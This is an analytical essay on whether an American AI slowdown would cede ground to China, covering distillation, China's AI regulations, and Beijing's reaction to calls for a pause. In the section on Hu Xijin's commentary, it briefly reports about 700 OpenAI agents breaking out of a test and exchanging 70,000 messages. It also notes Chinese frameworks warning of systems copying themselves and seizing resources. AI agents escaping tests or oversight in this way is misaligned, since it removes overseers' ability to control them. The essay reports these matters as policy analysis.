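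Observers disagreed about K3. *Kimi K3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, concluded that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open-source models advance simply by learning from American ones. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credited a small, talented team and strong research, but added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

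The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives K3's poor results on cyberattacks as a possible reason to think distillation mattered more. Public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with them, so anyone copying the models' answers would learn little about cyberattacks. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had not trained it for cyberattacks.

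### What Chinese developers have invented

Ding's evidence from 2023, that Chinese laboratories had produced nothing like OpenAI's InstructGPT, is now out of date. DeepSeek has since developed its own training method, GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. The method does not need a second large model to estimate how good each answer should be.

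DeepSeek also found a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed, which reduces the memory needed to run the model. Amodei called DeepSeek's work in this area particularly innovative, along with its progress in dividing a model into specialised parts and using only a few at a time. He called V3 the "real innovation" and thought R1 was much less interesting because it essentially replicated o1.

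American developers now also learn from Chinese ones. *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that have become central to American models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies cite Chinese models in their papers and favor American models only modestly. American patents hardly mention Chinese models, but Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use them more than they disclose.

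Most of the Chinese inventions make known methods cheaper. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed the modern large language model, the rules for predicting how models improve with more compute, and reasoning models. It doubts that labs with little compute will invent new methods faster than labs with more. Interconnects describes K3 as a success at scaling up known approaches.

*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a May 2026 essay in the journal American Affairs, says it is a "persistent myth" that Chinese companies can only copy, but also that people overstated DeepSeek's advances. Both points seem right. The 2023 essay was wrong if it led readers to expect China to stay years behind, and its account of Chinese research is out of date. Its observation that Chinese developers usually arrive second has held up much better.

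### Would slowing the leader slow the follower?

Critics of the China objection infer from this that an American slowdown would slow China too. *America First* notes that some people claim both that China could overtake the United States and that it advances by borrowing from American models, which are hard claims to reconcile. Anthropic's accusation supports the critics' inference because it attributes Chinese progress "in significant part" to abilities taken from American models.

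The essay also cites rough estimates by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, of how much different factors contributed to K3. The essay's author took them to mean that coordinated pacing in the United States would plausibly slow open models elsewhere, but did not know how confident Leech was in them. Leech made the estimates soon after K3's release, and outsiders can see little of how Moonshot trained the model, so the estimates are better treated as informed guesses than as measurements.

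A steady gap does not prove that Chinese developers depend on American research. Chinese models might stay seven months behind because they follow American ones, or because Chinese developers started later and advance on their own at about the same speed. Epoch AI suggests a third explanation, that the gap in abilities has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has. If compute is the main reason, slower American research would have little effect on China's speed.

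R1 and K3 suggest that cutting off one source of help would not stop Chinese progress. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not train R1 on it directly, yet R1 came out soon after o1. K3 came out five months after Anthropic had exposed Moonshot's campaign and announced stronger defences. Neither case is decisive, because DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, and Moonshot may have kept using data it had already collected.

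After an American halt, Chinese developers could still distil existing American models, reproduce published methods and use American AI tools in their own research. As in Gan's model, this help would run out only as they closed the gap.

After that they would have to rely on their own work, but they might not need a breakthrough to move ahead. Moonshot made K3 almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4 and improved on earlier Chinese models largely with known techniques. A Chinese developer could pass a paused American one the same way, by training a somewhat larger model somewhat more efficiently. A lack of American inventions might not slow it down, though its shortage of chips would.

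Chinese developers could also learn from one another. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Many of the Chinese labs release open-weight models, so a discovery at one can quickly help the rest. In 2023, Chinese developers had far fewer good domestic models to build on.

Past copying is therefore better evidence of how Chinese developers chose to work when American advances were available than of what they could do without them. A company that can easily get an answer from a competitor has little reason to use scarce compute to find it independently. Past copying does support the limited conclusion that China would probably advance more slowly if the United States slowed down, but it would not stop. No one knows whether it would keep half its speed or nine-tenths of it, and by the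 earlier calculation, that difference could change the length of a safe slowdown by years.

The effect would also depend on what American companies slowed. If they stopped training stronger models but kept selling their existing ones, as many pacing proposals would allow, distillation could continue. If they continued their research but held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy and the American lead might even grow. *America First* mentions this as a way to slow public progress while keeping the lead. But holding back models would do little to stop a company from losing control of an unreleased system in its own laboratory.

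## Do China's own AI rules hold its developers back?

How fast China's AI advances during an American slowdown would depend on Beijing's policies as well as on how much Chinese developers copy. China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States since 2022, and critics of the China objection infer that Washington has room to regulate too. Toner and colleagues argued this in 2023. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke complained in The Wire China that American policymakers hear that China has little intention of regulating AI.

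One version of the argument is that Chinese rules slow Chinese developers, which offsets the delay that American rules cause. Another is that rules of this kind slow nobody very much. If either is right, Congress could require audits fairly safely, but a slowdown is easier to defend only if China's rules do slow its developers.

### What the law requires

China has no comprehensive AI law, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Separate regulations cover particular uses of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, has led work on most of them.

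A regulation in force since March 2022 covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in their news and video feeds. The Communist Party had worried since 2017 that ByteDance's apps were weakening its control over public debate. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that officials added other concerns while drafting the rules. The regulation requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", but it also protects delivery workers whose schedules are set by algorithms and lets users turn off recommendations. It created a registry where developers disclose their training datasets and file security assessments of their own algorithms.

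China finished its rules on synthetic media five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. Providers must label content that could mislead people, register users under their real names and prevent fake news.

The regulation that matters most for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Its April draft, which Toner and colleagues cited, would have restricted training data to sources that complied with Chinese censorship. Early Chinese models, like others, had learned from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would have set companies back by months. Scholars publicly criticised the draft, and Baidu quietly lobbied against it. The final version required companies to censor a model's output only if the general public could see it.

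Since September 2025, companies have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. In March 2026 the government issued measures on ethics reviews, and in July new rules on humanlike chatbots, such as AI companions, came into force. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a shift from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk.

### One release, from testing to approval

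Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company screens the model's training data for forbidden material and asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

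The company next registers its algorithm with the central CAC and files the chatbot with the CAC's provincial office, a procedure that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. According to Sheehan in *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded in July 2026, the company then submits its test results and gives officials accounts and API access so that they can test the model themselves. Historically, officials have not asked for the weights, so they can check how the model answers but cannot examine its inner workings.

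Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch. A companion chatbot also needs a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Companies do not seem to repeat the whole process for every new version. Sheehan noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba have registered far fewer models than they have published on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub.

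Much of the supervision is informal. Until at least a year or two before the podcast, the CAC called in companies' policy staff every week, sometimes just to talk. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, said on the same podcast that no Chinese company had ever released a model publicly without first notifying the regulator or registering it. A company that exploited a loophole would damage the relationship with the regulator that it needs for its next product.

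### How far Beijing has relaxed enforcement

The rules delayed Chinese companies most in 2023. Sheehan said some held models back for three to six months while officials finished the regulation and worked through the first approvals. Other companies looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead.

Approval has since become more like registration. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). Because the regulation applied for only four and a half months of 2023, the monthly rate rose by only roughly 40 per cent, from about 14 to 20. Some of that increase may reflect more companies applying.

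Carnegie suggests two reasons for the easing. Officials had become more confident that companies could control what their models produced. They may also have realised that a chatbot does less political damage than social media, because it gives a forbidden answer to one person at a time, whereas a post can reach millions.

The remaining burden is mostly staff time, which Alibaba can spare more easily than a start-up can. When Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden. But companies include almost every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how much the rules slowed Zhipu's research.

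Officials still enforce the rules. The CAC's Shanghai office took special enforcement actions against generative AI companies in late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. A national campaign in 2026 led MiniMax to add safeguards against writing malicious code. Beijing has made it easier to get releases approved, but it could tighten approval again without passing a new law.

### Between control and growth

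Carnegie explains these changes as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen rules to help companies grow when they think their country is behind in technology, and tighten control when they feel strong. The economy matters too, because a government worried about jobs is less willing to frighten investors.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
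| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3 per cent in 2020 and 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer chatbot rules, delay to a general AI law |
| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak, with less venture capital for AI | Support for adoption, with signs of tighter control |

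Carnegie's account fits the softening of the 2023 draft well, but four periods are too few to test a theory with two causes, economic growth and confidence in Chinese technology. The first period also doesn't fit the economic explanation well, since growth was healthy between 2017 and 2020 yet the government imposed few rules on AI. Confidence seems to explain more than growth does.

When Carnegie published its paper in 2025, confidence in Chinese AI gave the government a reason to tighten control, while the economy gave it a reason to put growth first. The government urged state bodies to adopt DeepSeek's models, but it was also reported that provincial officials screened the company's investors and that some of its staff surrendered their passports. Carnegie did not predict whether control or growth would take priority.

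By late 2026 Beijing had tightened its control of AI somewhat, adding rules on AI ethics, companions and agents (which carry out tasks with little supervision) and proposing restrictions on exporting AI technology. Sheehan said in July that the government felt good about Chinese AI again and was more willing to intervene in companies. But it had not brought back the long approval delays of 2023, and it was still listening to industry. Lawyers who took part in consultations on the export restrictions said the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

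If Carnegie is right, the US could not rely on Chinese regulation to hold back China's developers during an American slowdown. Beijing eases the rules when it thinks China is behind, which is when catching up matters most to it. It might become confident enough to tighten them again once China had almost caught up, but by then the US would have lost most of its lead.

### Strict rules and a shrinking gap

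In June 2026 Sheehan used China's experience to argue against American opponents of regulation. Donald Trump had just signed an executive order that created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models 30 days before release. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version, which set the period at 90 days, because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

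Sheehan replied that China had "largely caught up" during four years under the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. He did not think the rules had caused this. He argued that money, talented researchers and compute matter far more than regulation, and that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. He added that American companies had regained some of their advantage during the previous year because they had more capital and compute.

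He also credited the way China regulates. Officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, reuse tools such as the algorithm registry and leave many details to technical standards that companies help write. Years of meetings taught regulators how the technology worked, which made enforcement more reasonable. The same rule could therefore burden companies more in a country whose regulators had less experience.

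Sheehan's facts need some qualification. The chatbot regulation had applied for less than three years when he wrote, and its worst delays came at the beginning. "Largely caught up" is also generous, given the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found. And there is no way to observe how Chinese developers would have done without the rules. They might have advanced even faster, and they could make up for lost time by copying American advances.

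Some of the same controls also help Chinese companies. Carnegie notes that regulation and censorship shielded the home market from major Western competitors, which let Chinese companies expand quickly. That protection partly makes up for the months a developer spends satisfying the censors. American rules would apply to foreign and domestic companies alike, so the Chinese record may understate how much similar rules would hold back an American developer.

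Even with these qualifications, a country can probably require testing of AI models before release without crippling its industry. China imposed much heavier testing than Trump envisaged in his order, and its developers became more competitive. This is good evidence for the most modest conclusion of critics of the China objection, that ordinary safety rules would barely weaken the United States.

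If China narrowed the gap with the United States under its own AI rules, the US government cannot expect the same rules to hold China back during an American slowdown. It is possible that the rules did slow Chinese developers but that their other strengths outweighed the effect, in which case the rules are only a weak constraint.

By the summer of 2026, American frontier developers faced government intervention too. ChinaTalk quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who described the American system for frontier models as "de facto involuntary licensing." Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said the first government action with a real global effect on a model provider was Trump's decision to take Anthropic's Claude Fable offline. China still had many more written rules, but an American developer with a very powerful model could face a more disruptive intervention.

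### Rules on release and limits on training

Nearly all the Chinese rules apply when a company offers AI to the public. None of them caps the compute a company may use for training or stops it from building a more capable model. The Chinese record therefore provides little evidence of what the United States would lose from a pause or a cap on research.

Delaying releases does not necessarily slow research. If every Chinese model took three months to approve, laboratories could keep training their next models during the review. Their research would continue at the same speed, but comparisons of release dates would make them look three months further behind than they were.

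Approval delays in China could make an American slowdown look safer than it is. If approvals accounted for three months of a seven-month gap, Chinese research would be only four months behind. If American developers then worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the American lead in research would last 8 months instead of 14. This example exaggerates the problem, because Chinese approvals have become easier and American companies also hold back finished models.

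Release rules can still slow research indirectly. A company that launches late earns less money to spend on chips, and employees who prepare filings have less time for other work. The rules may also have reduced the number of Chinese competitors, since some companies gave up on generative AI in 2023. These effects are far smaller than those of a limit on training.

China's AI rules largely do not cover internal use. The 2023 regulation's censorship duties do not apply to output that stays inside a company. The December 2025 draft on humanlike chatbots also left out in-house use and products for customers overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* A laboratory could therefore use its newest model to write code and run experiments before any official had tested it, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. The chatbot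 rules also do not restrain the armed forces, which could use a model without offering it to the public.

The Chinese proposal closest to regulating frontier models by size concerns exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models, citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster: more than 10^26 calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the ten best in the world.

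A company could train a model above these thresholds and sell access to it abroad through an app or over the internet without breaking the proposed rules, because the proposal does not count selling access as exporting technology. Companies that release open-weight models would get a licence automatically when they reported the release. The catalogue was still a draft, but a separate registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

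The automatic licences in the October draft matter for China's speed because they let companies keep publishing their models' weights. In July, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Stopping companies from publishing weights would also have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to build on one another's work.

### Which rules address catastrophic risk?

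Chinese regulators have written about losing control of AI, but mostly in guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework warned that future systems might obtain resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the principle of "preventing loss of control". Neither version requires a developer to stop training when a model shows such abilities.

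More specific guidelines on AI agents, issued in May 2026, call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Following the guidelines could make agents safer in ordinary use, but a company could do so without limiting how capable its next model is.

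China's pre-release tests focus on politics and social issues. Sheehan said in July that they did not cover hacking, although he expected the CAC to add it. A state-led safety benchmark for large models covers data leaks and false answers, among other concerns (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Scott Singer of Carnegie said in the New York Times that California's new law makes companies plan for a system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules focus on information and data protection.

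Sixteen Chinese companies have announced voluntary safety commitments similar to those that companies from several countries made in Seoul in 2024. China's standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

Stricter rules may be coming. A Chinese official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. In November the government said it was planning safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, as well as laws on data, compute and algorithms, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports. The summary gives no text or date for these rules. Binding standards on development could slow Chinese training directly, which the chatbot rules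 do not, but whether they did would depend on what they required.

A Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would test the existing system sooner. Zhipu's co-founder predicted one by the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expected it in February 2027. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add little to its existing checks to control such a model. Sheehan thought officials would probably add hacking tests first. If the jump in ability were large, he expected them to give the model to government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, then to big companies, and to the public only after those users had repaired their systems.

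Such a staged release might delay public access by months while Chinese developers and the state kept using the model. Sheehan also considered a more extreme response, a takeover of a leading laboratory by the security services. This could slow Chinese AI considerably, because the security services know less about running such companies and training models, and he thought it unlikely for much the same reason.

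## Is Beijing cautious enough about AI to slow down too?

China's AI rules mostly govern what companies offer the public, so they would do little to slow Chinese research during a US slowdown. Beijing could still slow research by other means if its leaders were worried enough. Some who doubt that a US slowdown would cede leadership to China think those leaders are cautious about AI, or at least not interested enough in AGI to exploit an American pause.

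Some Chinese officials and scientists fear AI systems that nobody can control. Of the worries behind China's caution about AI, only this one is a direct reason to stop making models more capable. Chinese leaders also fear that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control of the country, but they can respond by censoring a model's answers and watching who uses it. Officials and customers may dislike products that make mistakes, but a bank that distrusts a chatbot can wait for a better one, which gives developers a reason to train one.

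### What worries Beijing

The evidence of Beijing's caution is strongest on AI's political risks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, listed six major AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. The first, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), was the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that the ministry also worries about networks of AI accounts that could imitate ordinary people on an industrial scale.

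This fear has not made China want less AI. Cowhig notes that it still plans to advance on every front. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) sees preserving Party control as inseparable from China's AI effort, but still describes that effort as a race.

Chen also cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He worried that other countries could find flaws in Chinese software faster than China could repair them, though he did not accuse anyone of using the models against China. An official with that worry might well want an equally strong Chinese model as soon as possible.

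The evidence that China dislikes unreliable products is much weaker. Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its Ernie Bot, but the regulator was mainly concerned with politics. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese state banks prefer mature technologies to speculative ones, which may limit funding for ambitious research.

Chinese companies have often been quick to release new AI products. In early 2025, they put DeepSeek's models into products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE later launched a smartphone whose assistant operates apps by itself. Brookings reports that such phones soon had trouble accessing WeChat and other major apps. Companies that insisted on reliability would probably have waited longer to release these products.

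Beijing takes loss of control more seriously than it used to. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that the hacking ability of the best models has changed how Beijing sees AI's dangers, and that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among the government's concerns. The official safety framework and the guidelines on agents also mention loss of control.

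Chinese official statements call for caution on AI but require little of anyone. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said in early 2025 that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) describes the 2026 World AI Conference as promoting the "sound, safe, and orderly advancement of AI". A laboratory could endorse both statements without changing its plans. Sixteen Chinese companies have announced more specific safety commitments, but these are voluntary. None of these statements or commitments would oblige a developer to stop training if its model became dangerous or if American developers stopped.

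It is also hard to argue both that China fears losing control of AI and that it has no interest in AGI. In a debate ChinaTalk staged in 2025, the "Believer" pointed out that people who do not expect AI to transform the world have little reason to fear a catastrophe from it. If Chinese leaders become worried enough to slow down, they will probably also believe that AI could be decisive, and they might then decide to race.

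### The debate over whether China is racing

ChinaTalk wrote the debate as a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. For much of the dialogue, they interpret the same facts differently.

| Evidence | The Believer's reading | The Skeptic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* | Leaders adopted AGI as a goal | The term also means "general-purpose AI", and the Party's newspaper explained it that way |
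| DeepSeek's founder met the premier and Xi Jinping in early 2025 | The state recognised a company that seeks AGI | Such meetings are publicity, and hardware companies got the best seats |
| The Bank of China promised $140 billion for AI over five years | The state is paying for a national effort | The money also covers robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft |
| Nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 chips | Export controls kept the chips out | China had enough chips, but nobody believed in AGI enough to gather them |

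The Skeptic also looked at how ministries carried out the Politburo's instruction. The industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described would build data centres with 1,024 chips each, about a hundredth the size of the big American clusters. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent only $300 million, split among dozens of small studies.

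Chinese AI companies had also raised much less money. In early 2025 none of the major start-ups was valued above $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The funding promised by the Bank of China came to $28 billion a year, while OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $100 billion a year on their Stargate data centres.

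The Believer's best evidence was what the founders said. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". The head of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the retreat that became the Party's founding legend. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said AGI was his company's ultimate goal, and that whoever achieved it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global output. But Robin Li of Baidu said that nobody knew how to reach that level of intelligence, and the start-up 01.AI had backed away from building its own foundation models.

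Some public money was also going to companies with these ambitions. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. The local governments of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had announced AGI programmes that pooled compute and data, though the details emphasised health care, government services and self-driving cars. China's third national chip fund was worth $47 billion, but a government might want chips for many reasons besides AGI.

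ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It also objected to the question, because China has founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results, and investors who are undecided. That seems right, and it matters for a slowdown because the founders can keep training better models unless the state stops them.

Several of the facts have since changed. Zhipu has listed its shares, Moonshot has built K3, and the Chinese government has grown more confident. But the later evidence about state policy still mostly favours the Skeptic. For example, the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI.

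Science and technology, one of the plan's six areas of application, deserves more attention than the missing term. Cowhig notes that it includes AI-assisted discovery and automated research and engineering. A government could fund these just to design better batteries and medicines, but tools that automate research could also speed up AI research, whether or not the government had recursive self-improvement in mind.

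### Chan's other races

Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Chinese companies are racing to make AI more efficient, get it widely adopted and build it into physical machines. He thinks they talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, with exceptions such as Liang and Wu. But he also writes that they are "rushing to build world-class foundation models", so he does not claim that they have given up on the frontier.

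His examples of efficiency include quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. Alibaba uses it to halve the memory that some of its Qwen models need, with little loss of quality. Moonshot has built it into training, so its model works with four-bit numbers from the start. DeepSeek's V3.2 saved compute by concentrating on selected parts of a text, and nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning.

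Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, and developers on the platform now publish more new models based on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model. Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad, and several Chinese manufacturers are trying to produce humanoid robots by the thousand. China's latest five-year plan makes such "embodied AI" a target industry.

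The races in adoption and robotics support the claim that Beijing measures success by more than who has the best model. They might even mean that China would give up less in a joint slowdown, because it could keep spreading existing AI through its factories while frontier research slowed. Efficiency gains, however, can aid frontier research, because a company that needs half the memory to run a model can serve its customers with fewer chips and use the rest for research. Chinese developers would keep making these gains after an American halt.

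Chan attributes China's approach partly to government policy and partly to the shortage of chips and money. If companies build small, efficient models because Beijing prefers useful applications, they might keep doing so with more chips, but if they do it because they lack chips, they would stop when the shortage ended. The evidence does not clearly separate the two causes, since Beijing itself blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government rushing to reach AGI would probably have let them in.

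### Beijing's response in September 2026

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him calling for AI's "open and inclusive development", but he did not say whether China would slow down.

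It is unclear which part of Amodei's proposal he was rejecting. Xinhua presented his words as a response to calls for slower development, while ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented them as a response to the restrictions Amodei wanted to impose on China. Amodei had asked for both. He proposed to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, stop distillation and protect model weights from theft, and wrote that these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

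*瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a Global Times commentary that Beijing Daily reposted, called this plan a "Cold War script" for first strangling China to widen the gap and then offering talks on slowing down together. The phrase was the newspaper's, but the commerce ministry had also been angry that week. Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026) reports that on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, the ministry responded to American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry called distillation normal practice, said American companies did it to Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. It also said China was willing to hold talks on AI.

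Chinese commentators gave several reasons for distrusting the American proposal:

- **It would hold China back.** Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead.
- **It would benefit American companies.** Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted protection from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei's, said that AI companies raise their valuations by making the technology seem dangerous and strategically vital.
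- **Nobody would keep to it.** Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

Li Yuhua made the most developed argument, in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) compares a joint slowdown to the banquet at Hongmen, a story in which the host plans to have his guest killed. An agreement would need model tests, monitoring of compute and outside inspectors. Li expects all three to be based on American companies' existing standards, and the resulting rules to limit how far China could catch up. If China refused to join, the United States could accuse it of neglecting global safety.

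Li has a point, even if the Americans are sincere. If both countries worked at half speed, China would need about 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level, and the United States would stay just as far ahead for as long as the slowdown lasted. The arguments about companies' motives are weaker, because Anthropic could profit from a slowdown and still be right about the danger.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, took the danger seriously but saw it as an American problem. In *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), he described how about 700 of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and exchanged 70,000 messages. He argued that the United States had built an enormous brain without a body to match, because the country lacked electricity, factories and practical uses for AI, and that a brain with nothing to do would get into trouble. Chinese AI, he wrote, was developing healthily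 in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals.

Hu's explanation of the incident is poor, because a model trained by similar methods could misbehave in a similar test no matter how many factories its country had. But anyone who believes him has no reason to slow Chinese research, and several of his readers may be able to influence it.

Hostility also spread among the people who build Chinese models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read essay by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Liu expected AI to match him at this work within a year. He wrote that other companies would build the same systems even if he held back, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Online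 comments on the essay were overwhelmingly supportive.

One researcher's essay shows that a Chinese developer can expect AI to surpass people, dread the consequences and still see a reason to hurry. Many American researchers have reasoned the same way. The essay does not establish what DeepSeek intends, since it gives only one researcher's view.

### Could the stance change?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that Beijing's position is permanent. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, he attributes Beijing's reaction partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy, and says its position may well change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

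Singer's explanation fits the September statements, which were mostly about American motives. A proposal without new restrictions on China might have received a different answer. His prediction can also be tested soon, because forecasters expected a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos by early 2027.

An American slowdown could shrink the US lead before China sees a reason to slow down too, though. If American developers stop after seeing something alarming in a new model, and Chinese developers need to see the same thing in a model of their own, they will see it only when they have caught up. If the Americans instead continue at half speed and China trails by seven months, China will reach the alarming level after seven months, when the American lead will have shrunk to three and a half months. Chinese leaders could act sooner if a weaker model caused an accident or if they believed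 American warnings, but in September few Chinese commentators believed them.

Evidence of danger might also lead Beijing to limit access to a powerful model rather than delay training. Chen's response to Mythos suggests that when Americans have a frightening model, Chinese security officials think first about defending against it.

### Reading intentions from outside

The absence of AGI from Chinese plans is weak evidence that China has no secret AGI programme, because AGI would probably be absent even if it had one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such a programme, and a 90 per cent chance that Beijing would then leave AGI out of the AI+ plan. AGI's absence from the plan lowers the estimate only to about 18 per cent. The scattering of China's chips is better evidence, since a large programme would have to gather them. If outsiders would have a 70 per cent chance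 of detecting this, finding nothing lowers the estimate from 20 per cent to about 7.

Seven in ten may be too optimistic for a programme of moderate size. A project with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would use less than 4 per cent of the compute ChinaTalk estimates China has, and that estimate's uncertainty is 30 times the project's size. The project would need about 140 megawatts, as much as an ordinary commercial data centre might use. Foreign analysts could see the building from above without knowing what was running inside. A project five times as large would be harder to hide, because it would take nearly a fifth of the country's compute from companies that need it.

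China's past restraint also may not predict how it would act during an American slowdown. The Skeptic argued that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for about ten clusters of 100,000, and that only a lack of belief in AGI kept anyone from gathering them into clusters. If the Skeptic was right, China was less committed than many Americans feared, but it could also have sped up without waiting for more chips. Opinions can change quickly. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI delusional, said after R1's success that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

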